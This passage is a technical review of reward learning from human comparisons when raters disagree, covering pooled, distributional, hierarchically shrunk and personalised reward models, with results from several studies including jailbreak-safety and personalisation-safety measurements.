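Replies 1 and 2 almost tie, but reply 1 beats reply 3 more often (57% of the time, against 52% for reply 2). Reply 2 comes first if reply 3 makes up 2% of the replies in the dataset, but reply 1 comes first if reply 3 makes up 4%. More data in the same proportions would not change either result. Shirali and colleagues also estimated the rewards of political groups from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of 1,519 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking.

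Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling gives the same ranking as the average reward if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, under mild conditions on that distribution. If a minority has strong feelings about one particular reply, the distribution for that reply differs from the others.

### What unlabelled comparisons can reveal

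A better method could not reliably identify the right choice from the unlabelled data, because X would also win 51.4% of the time if everybody favoured it by 0.06, and then X would be the right choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from unlabelled comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can be. They assume that each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. The best method is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats head-to-head on average. If β is 5 and each person makes one comparison, even this method achieves only about 39% of the highest possible average reward for some populations. For large β, the worst case for ordinary reward learning is at least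 twice as bad as the worst case for Nash learning. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

Knowing which answers came from the same person helps detect disagreement, even without group labels. Suppose each person compares X and Y twice, independently. In the two-group example, 37% of people would choose X both times, compared with only 26% if everybody favoured X by 0.06. Shirali and colleagues use paired answers like these to correct for disagreement when training a language model directly on comparisons. The correction is approximate because two answers per person are enough to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people, but not their full distribution.

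Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, needs no labels at all. It gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, reply a has a normal distribution with mean μ_a and variance σ_a², and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A reply that divides people wins and loses less predictably than its mean suggests, so it gets a large variance.

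The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling the model which comparisons were which. An ordinary pooled model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. A distributional model initially did so for 32%. When they scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

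This method can flag a divisive reply, but it could not recover the +1 and −5. It treats the scores of X and Y as independent, so it does not capture that the people who dislike X are the ones who like Y.

### Partial pooling

A developer who does have labels must still decide how much the groups should share. A hierarchical model gives each group its own reward but assumes that these rewards are draws from one shared distribution, with mean μ and variance τ². The data from all the groups determine μ and τ², and each group's estimate then moves part of the way towards the mean. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. For a single quantity and group j, the formula is

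estimate = ω_j × group's own estimate + (1 − ω_j) × μ

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

where V_j is the variance of the group's own estimate due to limited data. If τ² is zero, the groups are identical and the formula gives full pooling. If τ² is very large, it gives separate models.

Suppose the average rating of a reply varies across groups with mean 1 and variance 1, and individual ratings within each group have variance 4. One group's ratings average 3. The last three columns show each approach's expected squared error over many such groups.

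| Ratings from the group | ω | Partially pooled estimate | Error, separate | Error, pooled | Error, partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, but the errors are calculated as if the modeller knew μ and τ². Two or three groups are too few to estimate τ² well. The errors are also averages over groups, so an unusual group with little data may still get a worse estimate from partial pooling than from its own data alone.

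*PEBS* applies the formula to individual raters in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. All 1,394 raters share one reward model, and each has a slope and an offset that convert the model's scores into that person's ratings. The root mean squared error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one conversion for everybody, 23.7 with a separate conversion for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Separate conversions needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared conversion. Partial pooling needed about five to beat it and did worse than it with three.

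Partial pooling made predictions worse for 28% of the raters. It also left the ranking of replies unchanged, because it only rescales and shifts each person's scores. The gains therefore come from accounting for differences in how people use the scale, not for disagreement about which reply is better. Demographic groups could not have replaced individual raters. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a detectable link with the conversions, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

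Hierarchical models can also account for how strict or lenient each expert is. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds an offset and a slope for each clinician to a Bradley-Terry model of answers to mental health questions. This model always ranked the question writer's preferred answer in the top three of five, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranked it last. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) applies shrinkage to whole rankings, pulling each person's order towards a central one.

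### Models of individual raters

A chatbot that can treat users differently doesn't always need to compromise between their preferences. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% another, always giving the more popular one disappoints 49% of people. A model of each person's reward avoids this, but few people will make thousands of comparisons, so such models also have to learn from other people's data.

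Variational preference learning, an influential early method, comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). One network maps a few of a person's comparisons to a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describe the person. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input. Training the two together makes the person's choices probable while keeping the distribution close to a common prior, much as a hierarchical model pulls groups towards a shared mean.

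They simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, which left a pooled model little chance of doing better than random guessing. With GPT-2 as the base model, a pooled model and distributional preference learning each predicted 50% of choices correctly, while their method predicted 75%. With four types of user, the first two each predicted 53% and their method 61%.

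The learned rewards also varied widely in scale from person to person. Poddar and colleagues dealt with this by replacing a person's reward for an item with the probability that the person would prefer it to a random alternative. This works for a personalised system, but a developer who averaged these probabilities over everyone would again be ranking items by Borda count.

Several newer methods instead use a shared network with a separate head for each person. Everyone's comparisons train the shared features, and only the weights in the head are specific to each person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, compared this approach with pooled and separate models, using language models to simulate the users. The shared-feature model beat the pooled model even with fewer than ten answers from a new user, and it needed about 25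 times less data than separate models to reach the same accuracy. They then asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each. The volunteers preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's ordinary replies 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

Rater labels matter while the network is learning its features, not just afterwards. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length. After ten comparisons from a new user, their shared-feature model predicted about 70% of that user's choices. They also refitted the final layer of a pooled model, trained without rater labels, to the new user, but this did not improve its predictions. A likely reason is that if as many people like long replies as dislike them, learning to measure length does little to improve a pooled model's predictions.

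Barreto and colleagues' analysis implies that when everyone agrees, modelling individuals brings no benefit and generally takes more data. It also shows that more comparisons from the same raters cannot make up for too few raters. Recent work has kept the general approach. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what users share from where they differ, and *PerSPL* (2026) supplements a user's few comparisons by predicting that user's opinion of replies nobody has judged.

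### Pooled, separate and partly shared models compared

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the three approaches. Its partly shared model is a single network with a learned description of each user. The model's loss combines a term for that user with a term for a generic user. The table shows how often each model predicted users' choices correctly.

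| Dataset | Training comparisons | Pooled | Separate | Partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 50,000 | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Personal-LLM | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| TL;DR | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

The users in P-SOUPS are simulated and have deliberately opposite tastes, so pooling fails completely. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models simulate the users, and their preferences conflict less sharply. TL;DR contains five real people's choices between summaries. These people mostly agree, and pooling slightly outperformed separate models at both sizes.

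With plenty of data, the partly shared model did best on all three datasets. But with only 1,000 comparisons on P-SOUPS, it did far worse than separate models, which the shrinkage formula would not predict. A neural network has to learn how to use its descriptions of users, whereas the right way to share is built into the formula. Variational preference learning also did worse here than in its first tests, scoring 74% on the full Personal-LLM data, the same as the pooled model.

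A small experiment with real raters found little difference between training one model for everyone and training separate models for clusters of raters. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), one model for 21 workers was right 52.1% of the time, and models for two clusters of those workers were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. All three did little better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether to pool.

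Dong and colleagues warn that personalising a reward model can make it less safe. Their starting model scored 92% on a safety test. Training on individual users lowered the score to 88% on the Personal-LLM dataset and 82% on P-SOUPS. Pooled training on the same datasets lowered it more, to 83% and 70%, so the drop seems to come more from the data than from treating users separately.

One of the eight Personal-LLM users disagreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time, the partly shared model 57% and the user's own separate model 71%. For six of the other seven users, the partly shared model was more accurate than the separate one. Its mean accuracy over all eight users was 84%, against 81% for separate models, so a developer who chooses the method with the best average also chooses a less accurate model for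 the minority user.
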